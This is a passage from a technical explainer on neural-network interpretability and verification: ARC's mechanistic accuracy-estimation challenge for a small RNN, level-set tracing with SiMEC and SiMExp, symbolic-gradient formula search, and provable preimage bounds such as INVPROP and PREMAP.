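where x is the number just read. Together they keep track of the largest number so far, or 0 if every number has been negative. Suppose n₂ + n₄ equals this running maximum, M. Then n₂′ = M, and n₄′ is the amount by which x exceeds M, or 0 if it doesn't. The new sum is therefore the new maximum.

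Units 6 and 7 build on this pair:

n₆′ = ReLU(n₂ − x) and n₇′ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x).

Unit 7 computes how far the latest number is below the maximum. Unit 6 does the same but ignores the number before the latest one, because n₂ lags one step behind. The table shows all four units at each step of the sequence 1, 3, 2, 0.

| Number read | n₂ | n₄ | n₂ + n₄ | n₆ | n₇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
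| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

After the third number, unit 7 is at 1 because 2 is 1 below the maximum. Unit 6 is at 0 because without the 3 the maximum would be 2. This is useful for the task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. Unit 1 combines the other four in the same way to leave out the number two places before the latest.

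ARC extended the idea to a hand-built network with 22 hidden units that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and reaches 99 per cent accuracy. But the trained network has only 16 hidden units, and ARC knows approximately what five of them do. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's units to those of the hand-built one. The rules above also use rounded weights, and the effect of the rounding grows for units that depend on several others. So ARC has no adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy. It expects that such an estimate would have to combine features with the piece-by-piece method, mostly by algorithm instead of by hand.

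### Whether the tests ask too much

Someone who has followed the table understands what units 2 and 4 do, but this understanding doesn't count on either of ARC's tests unless it improves an estimate of the accuracy. One could object that understanding doesn't normally require this. People can explain how a sorting algorithm works without being able to predict its running time better than they could by timing it.

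In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, argues that some phenomena in a neural network have no real explanation, and that it's unclear how to tell them apart from the ones that need explaining. For example, a language model that puts "Obama" after "Barack" has learned a fact about the world that can't be derived from its weights. He also thinks it would be extremely hard to decide how much of a limited explanation to devote to each part of a model's behaviour.

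Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, replied in a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that ARC's position had since become bolder. ARC now holds that everything in a purely computational system has an explanation, and that only facts about data from an unknown source need to be taken as given. The explanation should contain the structure the network learned. The estimation method handles unstructured detail and can resolve more of it with more computation.

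AlgZoo is an easier case in this dispute because its inputs come from a known distribution and its task has an exact definition, so there are no facts about the world to take as given. Matolcsi accepts that explaining individual networks trained on algorithmic tasks may not require such facts. The remaining objection is that matching sampling is a demanding standard. That is true for some purposes, since a researcher who only wants to know whether the network tracks a running maximum already has the answer.

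The standard seems fair for an account of why the network is right 95.3 per cent of the time. The leave-one-out idea leads to a network with an error rate of 1 per cent, but the trained network's error rate is 4.7 per cent. The account therefore leaves out the cause of most of the errors, and this would be easy to miss without a number to check against.

### Attempts since January 2026

ARC ended its post with a challenge to estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network mechanistically, with a mean squared error no larger than sampling gives for the same amount of computation. Because a single good estimate could be luck, the method has to work on average over copies of the network with noise added to the weights or, better, over networks trained from different random starting points.

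Two readers soon posted partial accounts. One, commenting on *AlgZoo*, found that the recurrent inputs to units 1, 6, 7 and 8 are close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The fit explains 99.2 per cent of the variance overall, but only about 95 per cent for some subsets. The reader had not examined most of the other units and had only partly worked out how the network's weights produce this pattern.

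When Keane set all the numbers except the two largest to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100 per cent, which suggests that the smaller numbers cause its errors. In his account, the hidden state moves along a spiral as the sequence goes on, and the output matrix converts the angle into a position. A smaller offset separates the cases where the largest number comes first from those where it comes second. Keane then recorded which ReLU units are on at each step for every pair of positions. With these activation patterns fixed, every step is linear and the steps combine into a single matrix.

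This replaces an astronomical number of linear regions with a separate calculation for each of the 90 ordered pairs of positions. But it describes the network on inputs where the network makes no errors, so this description can't by itself give the 4.7 per cent error rate. Someone replied asking Keane to turn his account into an estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them.

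A commenter on *Returning to ARC* (2026), the post in which Christiano announced his return, makes a stronger claim, that a tool called ATLAS has computed the accuracy of the 432-parameter network exactly from its weights. According to the commenter's AI-written summary, the network errs only when two numbers adjacent in rank are too close to separate, and the computed accuracy of 0.953019 matches the sampled one exactly. The code is private, so others can't check it. The exact match is also a reason for doubt, because even with a million samples, a sampled accuracy has a standard error of about 0.0002, so an independent exact calculation would almost certainly differ from it before the sixth decimal place. The two figures may come from the same set of runs. The challenge also requires a comparison of error against computation across different networks, which the summary doesn't give.

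As of August 2026, ARC still regarded the problem as open. In the same comments, someone replying from ARC's side wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models "would be a huge milestone for us".

ARC has made progress on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method for estimating the average output of a feedforward network with random weights. The method starts from the Gaussian distribution of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that for ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matches sampling's error while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

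The method relies on the activations staying close to a Gaussian distribution, so that it only has to track the simplest departures from one. Training can make specific, more complicated departures important, and ARC has not yet found a way to identify which ones to track. ARC also set a public contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, but the contest networks have random Gaussian weights too, so a winning entry would not necessarily help explain the 432-parameter network.

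## Using gradients to trace a level set and name what it holds constant

ARC explained its ten-parameter network by going through the linear pieces, but a 432-parameter network has far too many pieces for that. Gradients are much easier to get, because automatic differentiation can compute them at any input, even in very large networks, before anyone understands the weights. A level set runs at right angles to the gradient, so we can trace it by taking small steps at right angles to the gradient. The gradient directions can also help us find a formula for the quantity that stays constant along the level set.

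### The pullback metric

Let J be the Jacobian at some input. A small step v changes the output by about Jv, and the squared length of that change is

|Jv|² = vᵀJᵀJv.

The matrix JᵀJ is the pullback metric, which defines the length of a small input step as the distance the output moves. Unlike an ordinary metric, which gives every nonzero step a positive length, it gives length zero to any step in a null direction.

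Benfenati and Marta illustrate this with the linear map that sends (x₁, x₂, x₃) to (x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃, 3x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃). The rows of its pullback metric are (10, 5, 17), (5, 5, 9) and (17, 9, 29). Multiplying this matrix by the vector (8, 1, −5) gives zero, so (8, 1, −5) is a null direction, and every preimage is a straight line in that direction.

The null directions are the eigenvectors of JᵀJ with eigenvalue zero. Each other eigenvalue is the squared rate at which the output changes along its eigenvector. With a single output, the gradient is an eigenvector with eigenvalue |∇f|², and every direction perpendicular to it has eigenvalue zero.

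A straight step in a null direction keeps the output constant only to first order. The output stays exactly the same along a curve whose direction is null at every point, because its rate of change along the curve is always zero. Tracing a level set means approximating such a curve.

### Following the null direction

Benfenati and Marta's algorithm for this is SiMEC, short for Singular Metric Equivalence Class. The first version handles networks with one more input than outputs, where the null direction is unique except for its sign. From a chosen starting point, it works as follows:

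1. Compute J at the current point and form JᵀJ.
2. Find the unit eigenvector whose eigenvalue is zero. (Rounding errors can make this eigenvalue slightly positive or negative.)
3. If the eigenvector makes an angle of more than 90° with the previous step, reverse it.
4. Move a distance δ along it.
5. Repeat from the new point.

The third step is necessary because an eigenvector routine may return either v or −v. Without it, the path could reverse repeatedly along a closed curve and never complete the loop. With two inputs and one output, always rotating the gradient by 90° in the same direction avoids the problem.

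The curve tanh x₁ + tanh x₂ = 1 shows how large the error of one step can be. At its symmetric point, (0.549, 0.549), the unit tangent is (1, −1)/√2. A step of 0.1 along it leads to (0.620, 0.479), where the output is 0.9963, so the step has changed the output by about −0.0037. The second-order term accounts for nearly all of this:

½δ² tᵀHt = ½ × 0.01 × (−0.75) = −0.00375.

These errors add up because tᵀHt is negative everywhere on this curve, so every tangent step lands on the side nearer the origin. Each step's error is proportional to δ², and a path of a given length takes a number of steps proportional to 1/δ. The total drift is therefore proportional to δ, and halving the drift takes twice as many steps.

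A correction along the gradient reduces the drift with less computation. At (0.620, 0.479) the gradient is (0.696, 0.802), with length 1.062. Raising the output by the missing 0.0037 requires a move of 0.0037/1.062, or about 0.0035, along the gradient. At the new point, (0.622, 0.481), the output is too low by about 0.000005, roughly 800 times less than before. Atzmon and colleagues use the same Newton step to find points on a level set. With several outputs and a target value y, the correction is Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹(y − f(x)).

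SiMEC doesn't include this correction and relies on small steps instead. On the circle network, the earlier network with nearly circular level curves, Benfenati and Marta took 1.5 million steps of 0.000002, and the output stayed at 0.154072 to six decimal places. With 150 steps of 0.05, the points soon left the curve. By Pythagoras' theorem, a tangent step of length δ from a circle raises the squared distance from the centre by δ². If the level sets were perfect circles, those 150 steps would raise the squared distance from 0.125 to 0.5, doubling the radius.

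Benfenati and Marta also track the path's "energy", the sum of the squared rates of change that the metric gives for each step. They report a total of about 10⁻²¹ for the long run. But if one evaluates the metric only at the start of each step, the energy is almost zero by construction, because the algorithm chooses a null direction there. For the step of 0.1 on the tanh curve, it would be exactly zero, even though the output fell by 0.0037. Comparing the output at each point with the output at the start of the path is a better test.

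### Sweeping across level sets

Benfenati and Marta recover the preimage of an interval by combining SiMEC with a second algorithm, SiMExp (Singular Metric Exploring). SiMExp steps along an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue, which moves the path to a different level set. If the network has one output, this eigenvector points along the gradient.

Suppose a classifier gives an input a probability of 0.92 and one wants the surrounding region where the probability is between 0.90 and 0.94. One traces the level set through the input with SiMEC, takes a small SiMExp step, traces the new level set, and repeats until the output leaves the interval. Then one returns to the first input and does the same in the opposite direction. This produces a family of closely spaced curves, with no guarantee about the points between them. The stopping rule is worth checking before implementing this, because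 the printed pseudocode stops when the output is inside the interval.

Benfenati and Marta tested this on a classifier with three hidden layers of five sigmoid units. The network learned to separate points above y = sin x from points below it, for x between −π and π and y between −1 and 1, with a loss of about 0.0007. Starting from (0, −0.015), where the output was 0.504, they traced the inputs whose outputs were within 0.1 of that value. These inputs formed a narrow band that followed the sine curve closely.

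The sweep for outputs above 0.9 was less successful. It started from (0, 0.5), where the output was 0.9999, and covered most of the upper region but missed an area near the top edge between about x = 0.2 and x = 2.2. The level curves there cross the SiMExp path only above y = 1, and the sweep had stopped at that edge of the allowed range. When Benfenati and Marta extended the sweep to y = 1.5, it found the missing curves. They suggest that other starting points would also have worked.

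SiMExp follows a single line through the input space, so the sweep also misses any component of a level set that the line never meets.

At the edge of the data range, one can either stop or project each new point back to the nearest allowed one. Projection keeps the inputs meaningful, but it generally moves the point in a direction that changes the output. On the parabola network described earlier, the path followed the target's level curve less closely near the edge with projection than without it.

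### What the traced curves depend on

SiMEC traces the network's level sets, which can differ from those of the function the network was trained to learn. When Benfenati and Marta stopped training the circle network early, at a loss of 0.002, the traced curve was egg-shaped. The output still stayed constant along the curve to within 0.000001, so the egg shape came from the network's error rather than from the tracing.

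Benfenati and Marta found the same with a gas. For one mole of an ideal gas, temperature equals pressure times volume divided by a constant, so the level sets are curves of equal temperature, called isotherms. A sigmoid network with hidden layers of 5, 10, 10 and 5 units learned to predict temperature with a loss of about 0.000002 on normalized data. Starting from a volume of 0.03 m³ and a pressure of 175,000 Pa, SiMEC traced a curve close to the true isotherm, at about 631 K. When the network's loss was 0.0011, the traced curve was no longer an isotherm. The test on a band of temperatures is harder to interpret, because Benfenati and Marta compare the traced band with isotherms at 528 K and 628.9 K, and the starting point is hotter than both.

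The theory behind the algorithms assumes smooth activations and full-rank weight matrices. Smoothness keeps the null direction from jumping from one point to the next. But full-rank weights don't rule out critical points, as the earlier example of three crossing lines shows. At a critical point of a network with one output, JᵀJ is the zero matrix, so every direction is null and the algorithm has no basis for choosing one.

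One of the published tests should run into this problem. For the circle network, Benfenati and Marta sweep all outputs within 0.05 of 0.148 and describe the result as a ring. But the network approximates e^(x² + y² − 2), whose minimum of about 0.135 lies within that interval, so the true preimage is a full disc with a radius of about 0.62. A sweep inwards would reach the critical point at its centre.

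### More dimensions and ReLU

Benfenati and Marta (2024), in *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III*, extend the method to preimages of any dimension. Following every null direction is impractical when there are many. By their count, doing so for ten rounds on the 774-dimensional preimage of a digit classifier would produce 2⁷⁷⁴⁰ points. They instead choose a random combination of null directions at every step, which adds only one new point per step. The resulting random walk moves away from its start slowly. On a flat preimage, it is typically only about 32 step lengths away after 1,000 steps.

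They tried this on a convolutional network that classified MNIST digits with 98 per cent accuracy. Over 1,000 steps with δ = 0.0001, the network's probability for an image of a 0 stayed at 99.78 per cent, and for an image of a 5 it stayed at 99.64 per cent. With the same settings, SiMExp turned a 4 into an image that the network gave a 70.5 per cent chance of being a 9 and a 29.7 per cent chance of being a 4. (These add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least one of them is wrong.)

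The constant probabilities are hard to interpret without knowing how far the images moved. If every step had length δ, even a straight path would move the image by only 0.1, the same distance as changing one pixel by 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. But the algorithm as printed doesn't fix the length of the random combinations, so the images may have moved much further. A test of the method on images should report that distance.

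The 2024 paper also covers ReLU. Null steps are exact within a linear region, so they don't drift there, but the null direction can change abruptly at the boundaries between regions. Benfenati and Marta claim that an equivalence class never crosses such a boundary, so one version of their algorithm stops when the metric jumps. The claim holds for a single ReLU layer, because switching a unit on or off changes that layer's output, but it fails for whole networks. The level set ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) = 1 is a single connected line that bends at (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the stopping rule would return only the segment between the bends. On the hexagon described earlier, it would return one side out of six. A better rule is to find the new null direction at the boundary and continue.

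### Transformers

*Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024) applies the two algorithms to transformers, where the input is the list of vectors that represent a text's tokens or an image's patches. The user can choose which tokens or patches may change and keep the rest fixed. SiMEC then searches for changes that keep the prediction the same, and SiMExp for changes that alter it. As with Jiang and Haghtalab's results, the vectors the algorithms find usually don't correspond to any token.

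The pullback metric also measures how sensitive the prediction is to each token. Benfenati and colleagues take the largest eigenvalue for each token's vector, which is the squared rate at which the output changes when that vector moves in the direction that affects the output most. When a hate speech detector labelled one sentence as offensive, the tokens with high values included "politicians", "corrupt" and a fragment of "deceitful". When a model filled a gap in another sentence with "ham", the tokens with the highest values were "pizza" and "cheese". The values describe only very small changes to the vectors, so they don't show how replacing a word would change the output.

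Their default step length for SiMEC is 1/√λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the metric. They recommend small steps, but this default can be large. A step of that length in the steepest direction would change the output by about 1, which is the entire range of a probability. At the symmetric point of the tanh curve, λ is 1.125 and the default step is 0.94. A step of that length along the tangent lowers the output from 1 to 0.72. The drift depends on how quickly the null direction turns, but λ measures only how steep the function is.

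Cost is another obstacle. For ten tokens of 768 numbers each, JᵀJ has 7,680 rows and columns, and the time needed to find its eigenvectors grows with the cube of that number. For a classifier with few outputs, a null step doesn't require the full matrix. One can draw a random vector r and subtract the part that changes the output:

v = r − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹Jr.

With ten logits, the only matrix to invert has ten rows and columns. (With softmax probabilities, one again has to leave one out.)

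### From a curve to a formula

A traced level set is a list of points. In the gas experiment, anyone who knows the ideal gas law can see that pressure times volume is constant along the curve, but for most networks nobody knows in advance which quantity to look for. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (Wetzel, 2024) automates the search.

Suppose a network f has learned a quantity g but returns it in a distorted form, f = φ(g), where φ is a smooth function that never maps two values of g to the same output. Then f and g have the same level sets with different values attached, so each is a relabelling of the other. By the chain rule,

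∇f = φ′(g)∇g.

The factor φ′(g) is a single number at each input, so the two gradients are parallel. For the gas, any network that depends only on pressure times volume has a gradient proportional to (V, P) at the point (P, V), whatever the network does with the product afterwards. Dividing each gradient by its length removes φ, and what remains is a direction that depends only on the level sets. (φ′ must also never be zero. The function x³ is one-to-one, but its derivative vanishes at 0.)

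Conversely, if the gradients of f and g are parallel everywhere, moving along a level set of g doesn't change f, so f is constant on each component of that level set. If every level set of g has only one component, f is a function of g. Wetzel states the converse without this condition, but it can fail when a level set has several components. For example, suppose g(x) = x² between −1 and 1, and f(x) is x² for x ≥ 0 and 2x² for x < 0. Both functions have continuous derivatives, which always have the same sign and are both zero at x = 0. But g is 0.25 at both −0.5 and 0.5, while f is 0.5 at the first and 0.25 at the second, so f isn't a function of g. Parallel gradients therefore identify a quantity only up to a relabelling of its values, which may differ from one component to another.

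### Searching for the formula

Wetzel trains a two-class classifier and removes its final sigmoid, which leaves the logit f. He then computes the gradient of f at each data point, except where the classifier's probability is below 0.0001 or above 0.9999, and scales each gradient to length 1. A genetic algorithm builds formulas from the inputs, constants, addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sine and exponential, and keeps changing those whose gradient directions best match the classifier's. It measures error as the mean squared difference between the unit gradients of the formula and of f. At each point, the squared difference is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two gradients, so it is 0 for the same direction, 2 for a right angle and 4 for opposite directions.

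The search returns a list of formulas, from short and inaccurate to long and accurate. In most of Wetzel's experiments, the correct formula was the one at which a small increase in length brought the largest gain in accuracy.

In one experiment, the classes depended on whether x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) was greater than 1. The network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and trained on data sampled from 10,000 points with 1 per cent noise. The search recovered x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃). One can see why the gradients contain enough information for this. The formula's gradient is

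(2x₁, cos(x₂ + x₃), cos(x₂ + x₃)).

The gradient's last two entries are always equal, so (0, 1, −1) is a null direction at every input, and the output depends on x₂ and x₃ only through their sum. The ratio of the first entry to the others then helps determine the rest of the formula. The gradient doesn't determine the threshold of 1, because adding a constant doesn't change a gradient, but one can recover the threshold afterwards by fitting a function of a single variable.

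This formula also shows why the condition on components matters. For values above 1, its level sets have one sheet where x₁ is positive and another where x₁ is negative. If the data include both signs, matching gradients can't show whether the network gives both sheets the same output. Comparing the outputs for inputs that differ only in the sign of x₁ would show whether it does.

A simpler method is to search directly for a formula that reproduces the right answers, without using a network. With the same search settings, this recovered three of six decision formulas. Wetzel also gives a case where the direct search finds a different formula from the one the network uses. In the first class, x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ were both greater than 1, and in the second both were less than 1, so either product could separate the classes. The direct search returned x₁x₂, while the gradient search on the network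 returned x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. The network's logit was strongly correlated with this sum but only weakly with either product. Gradients can therefore be used to distinguish rules that give the same answers on the data but depend on different quantities.

### When the formula is wrong, or there isn't one

The previous section showed that a network can classify perfectly and still have bent level sets. With A = B = 2, p = s = 0.5 and q = r = 1.5, the gradient of the two-number network is parallel to (1, −1) only near the diagonal, and to (1, −2) or (3, −2) elsewhere. No relabelling of x₀ − x₁ has a gradient in either of the last two directions. A search over all the data would have to compromise between the three directions or find a longer formula.

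This may explain one of Wetzel's failures. The classes depended on whether

x₁x₂ / ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²)

was greater than 1, but the search returned x₁x₂ − ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²). Wetzel thinks it probably found an approximation to the division. But a ratio of two positive numbers is greater than 1 exactly when their difference is greater than 0, so both formulas have the same decision boundary, and they differ only in their other level sets. The network may actually have learned the difference, in which case the search was right about the network. One could check by comparing the logit with each formula, as Wetzel did for the two products.

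Another result is an approximation at best. For the target x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂², the search found −0.712x₁ + x₂, which Wetzel squares and rescales to get x₁² + 2.81x₁x₂ + 1.97x₂². Squaring the printed formula gives a negative middle term, so one of the signs is probably a misprint. Even with the sign corrected, the level sets of the search's formula are parallel lines, while those of the target are mostly hyperbolas. The two can look alike over a limited range of inputs but differ outside it.

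Noise changes a gradient's direction more when the gradient is short. An error of length 0.1 turns a gradient of length 1 by at most about 6°, but it can reverse one of length 0.05. Scaling both gradients to length 1 then gives them equal weight in the search. Wetzel advises against sigmoid, tanh and ReLU in the hidden layers because they produced numerical artefacts, and uses ELU, a version of ReLU without the corner. This limits the method's use on networks that someone else has already trained. His data had only 1 per cent noise, so the experiments don't show how well the search works with noisier data.

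With several outputs, matching the gradients one by one no longer works. For example, suppose one network with three inputs returns (x₁, x₂) and another returns (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂). Every preimage of both is a line parallel to the x₃ axis, and each pair of outputs determines the other. But neither gradient of the first network is parallel to either gradient of the second. The two networks share a null direction, or equivalently the plane that their gradients span, so a search would have to compare planes instead of single directions. Wetzel notes that his method can't capture information spread over several neurons. He refers to a companion article with Zakaria Patel, *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (2024), which applies the approach to latent spaces, the internal representations that a network builds from its inputs.

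A short formula may also not exist. All of Wetzel's data came from short formulas with two to six inputs, and the search allowed formulas of up to 30 nodes, where each variable, constant or operation counts as one. There is no reason to expect that 30 nodes could express what makes 784 pixels look like a 4. The search would still return a list of formulas for a network that recognizes digits, and the main sign that none of them describes it would be a large remaining angle between the gradients.

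## Bounding a whole preimage with guarantees

Tracing a level set can't prove that every component was found, because a path or a sweep finds only the components it meets. Random sampling can also miss components. If a component fills 1/10,000 of the allowed inputs, 10,000 random samples have about a 37 per cent chance of missing it completely, and taking more samples reduces that chance but never to zero.

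The gap matters most when the missed inputs are failures. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, train a network to mark the states from which a controller can keep a system safe. Earlier training methods searched for the network's mistakes by following gradients, and could find none even when some remained. A much slower formal verifier would then find one, and the cycle would repeat.

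### Inner and outer bounds

An under-approximation of a preimage is a simpler set that provably lies inside it, and an over-approximation is one that provably contains it. Every input in the under-approximation has the output property that defines the preimage, and every input outside the over-approximation lacks it. Inputs between the two are undecided. Coverage is the share of the preimage's volume that the under-approximation fills. The corresponding measure for an over-approximation is the ratio of its volume to the preimage's, which is at least 1.

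In the hexagon example from the section on ReLU networks, f is a sum of three ReLUs, and the set f ≤ 1 is the hexagon with its interior, which has an area of 2√3, or about 3.46. If u₁ points along the x₁ axis, the smallest upright box around the hexagon is 2 wide and 2.31 high, with an area of about 4.62. The preimage fills 75 per cent of this box, so the ratio of the box's area to the preimage's is 1.33. The largest upright rectangle that fits inside the hexagon is 2 wide and 1.15 high, which gives a coverage of two thirds. The region between the two rectangles contains points in the preimage, such as (0, 1), and points outside it, such as (1, 1).

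An over-approximation made of two pieces that don't touch can also show that the preimage has at least two components, provided each piece contains a known point of the preimage. A gap in an under-approximation doesn't prove this, because the inputs in the gap may also belong to the preimage.

All of these methods look only at inputs in a bounded region C. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023), by Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, defines the restricted preimage of a set of outputs O as

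{x ∈ C : f(x) ∈ O}.

A guarantee about this set says nothing about inputs outside C.

### Exact enumeration

Since a ReLU network is affine on each linear region, one can in principle compute its preimages one region at a time. Within a region, a condition such as "the first score is the highest" becomes a list of linear inequalities on the input. Together with the inequalities that define the region, they give a polytope, which may be empty. The preimage is the union of these polytopes over all regions.

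In 2020 Matoba and Fleuret computed exact preimages for networks from VCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance system. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, ran that method on the VCAS networks to find the inputs where the first of nine scores is the highest. On average it took 6,352 seconds (about an hour and three quarters) and returned 131 polytopes. They didn't test the method on larger control networks because it doesn't scale to them.

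Marzari and some of his colleagues proved in 2023 that the exact problem is #P-hard. The class #P consists of counting problems in which each proposed solution is quick to check, such as counting the ways to make a logical formula true. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as all of these. An algorithm that computed every network's preimage exactly in polynomial time would therefore make them solvable in polynomial time too, and P would equal NP.

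But #P-hardness describes the worst case over all networks, so a particular network may still be easy. The hexagon network has six linear regions, and one can write its preimages down by hand. The result also concerns exact answers, so it leaves open whether one can quickly cover 90 per cent of a typical preimage. However, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *PREMAP* that ordinary network verification, which means deciding whether any input in a region breaks a given condition, is already NP-complete. That amounts to deciding whether a preimage is empty, so in the worst case it is hard even to find out whether there is anything to approximate.

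### Replacing a ReLU with two lines

Most approximate methods bound the network between two linear functions of the input. Suppose a unit's weighted sum z lies between l and u for every input in the region. If u is at most 0 the unit is always off, and if l is at least 0 it is always on. Otherwise the unit is "unstable", and

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over this range. It is furthest from the graph at z = 0, where it is too high by −ul/(u − l). For a range from −2 to 2 this error is 1, but for a range from −0.1 to 2 it is only about 0.1.

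The method works back from the output, replacing each ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the coefficient in front of it. This gives two linear functions of the input, one that is never above the output in the region and one that is never below it. For the condition f ≤ 1, the inputs where the upper function is at most 1 form an under-approximation of the preimage, and those where the lower function is at most 1 form an over-approximation.

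For the hexagon network on the square where both coordinates run from −2 to 2, the three weighted sums have ranges of ±2, ±2.73 and ±2.73, so the upper lines are (z₁ + 2)/2, (z₂ + 2.73)/2 and (z₃ + 2.73)/2. The three sums add up to zero, so adding the lines gives the constant bound f ≤ 3.73. This bound is above 1 everywhere, so the under-approximation is empty. On the smaller square from −0.53 to 0.53, the same calculation gives f ≤ 0.99. That whole square is therefore certain to lie in the preimage, though it covers only 32 per cent of the preimage's area.

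The lower lines give a much tighter bound here. Setting α to 1 for the first unit and 0 for the others gives f ≥ x₁, which rules out every input with x₁ > 1. Each of the six ways to set the three αs to 0 or 1 without making them all equal gives one side of the hexagon, so together they give an over-approximation that equals the preimage. This works because all the output weights are positive, so the lower bound uses only lower lines. In most networks some weights are negative, and the errors of the upper lines affect both bounds.

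Zhang and colleagues illustrate the bounds with a small network trained to decide which of four parking lots contains a point in a 2 × 2 square. The network has two hidden layers of ten units each. Lot 1 is the part of the square where both coordinates are at most 1. For the score of lot 1 minus the score of lot 2, relaxation gives the lower bound −4.12x₁ + x₂ + 2.98 and the upper bound −12.23x₁ − x₂ + 15.18. At (0.5, 0.5) the lower bound is 1.42, so lot 1 must score higher than lot 2. At (1.5, 0.5) the upper bound is −3.67, so the network can't choose lot 1. At (0.9, 0.1) the bounds are −0.63 and 4.07, so they don't determine which lot scores higher, even though the point is in lot 1.

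### INVPROP

These bounds use only the range of the inputs. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023), by Kotha, Brix and colleagues, introduces INVPROP, which also uses the condition on the output to narrow the ranges of the inputs and hidden units.

Suppose we start again from the square of area 16 on the hexagon network and require f ≤ 1. The lower lines then limit x₁ to ±1 and x₂ to ±1.15, which shrinks the square to the bounding box of area 4.62. The second and third weighted sums now have ranges of ±1.5 instead of ±2.73, so their upper lines fit more closely. In a deeper network, closer lines can narrow the ranges again, so INVPROP repeats the process. With a single hidden layer and positive output weights, one round is enough to find the box.

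Repetition can't remove all the slack. A mixed-integer program, which treats each ReLU exactly, would give a tighter set than the linear relaxation, but even that set may be larger than the preimage. Kotha and colleagues therefore also split the input region in two at some value of one coordinate, bound the preimage in each part, and take the union. Repeated splits tighten the over-approximation.

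INVPROP gives only over-approximations, and Zhang and colleagues note that it doesn't extend directly to under-approximations. In the hexagon example, using the narrower ranges to prove that an input satisfies f ≤ 1 would be circular, because those ranges hold only for inputs that already satisfy f ≤ 1.

### PREMAP

PREMAP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, produces both kinds of approximation. For an under-approximation it works as follows:

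1. Bound the network over the whole input region and keep the polytope where the bounds guarantee the property.
2. Use random samples to estimate which part of the region has the largest volume of preimage still missing.
3. Split that part in two.
4. Compute new bounds in each half, and adjust the αs to make the guaranteed polytopes as large as possible.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimated coverage reaches a target.

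The result is a list of polytopes that don't overlap. Stopping early still gives a valid, though smaller, under-approximation. In early rounds the guaranteed polytope is often empty, as it was for the hexagon on the large square. PREMAP therefore chooses its input splits by a smooth score of how close the sampled points come to satisfying the bounds, which lets it compare splits even when no point satisfies them.

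A split can halve the range of one input. This works well with few inputs, but halving every range once produces 2^d parts for d inputs, which is more than a million for twenty inputs. A split can instead use the sign of an unstable unit's weighted sum. The unit is then on in one part and off in the other, so its relaxation error disappears from both. In the hexagon network, splitting on all three units gives six triangles, and their union is the exact preimage.

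*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, by Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, presents PREMAP2, a faster version of PREMAP. When choosing a unit to split on, the original gives priority to those that divide the samples evenly, while PREMAP2 mainly splits on units whose relaxation error strongly affects the final bound. PREMAP2 also draws new samples when a part contains too few, and it skips the computationally intensive optimization for parts that need no further work.

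### How far the guarantees reach

The 2026 version of the PREMAP2 paper reports these averages for five small control networks. All runs split only on hidden units and used only a CPU. The targets were 90 per cent coverage and a ratio of 1.1 for the first two tasks, and 75 per cent coverage and a ratio of 1.25 for the others.

| Task | Coverage from inside | Time | Ratio from outside | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
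| Parking | 100% | 0.2 s | 1.02 | 0.2 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (VCAS) | 96% | 0.8 s | 1.06 | 0.06 s |
| Lunar lander, "fire main engine" | 75% | 30 s | 1.20 | 1.6 s |
| Cart-pole, "push left" | 78% | 21 s | 1.24 | 3.1 s |
| Dubins rejoin, an aerospace task | 47% | 596 s | 1.24 | 2.1 s |

With the same settings, the original PREMAP reached 49 per cent on the lunar lander and 27 per cent on cart-pole before the ten-minute limit. It certified nothing on Dubins rejoin. Splitting on inputs might have worked better for cart-pole and Dubins rejoin.

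Björklund and colleagues also tested two classifiers of 32 × 32 colour images of traffic signs. One was a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 300 units, and the other was a convolutional network with 28,800 activations in its first layer. They held most of each image fixed and let the pixels in a patch take any colour. Patches ranged from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels, so up to 108 numbers could vary. The preimage is the set of patches that leave the classification unchanged. PREMAP2 reached 90 per cent coverage within ten minutes for 85 per cent of the images with the fully connected network and 70 per cent with the convolutional one. The original PREMAP did so for 50 and 36 per cent, respectively.

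These coverage figures give the share of patches that are provably harmless. They don't show that the classifier withstands an attack, because an attacker chooses the patch and needs only one harmful one, which could lie anywhere outside the certified polytopes. To rule out every attack, one has to show that an over-approximation of the set of harmful patches is empty.

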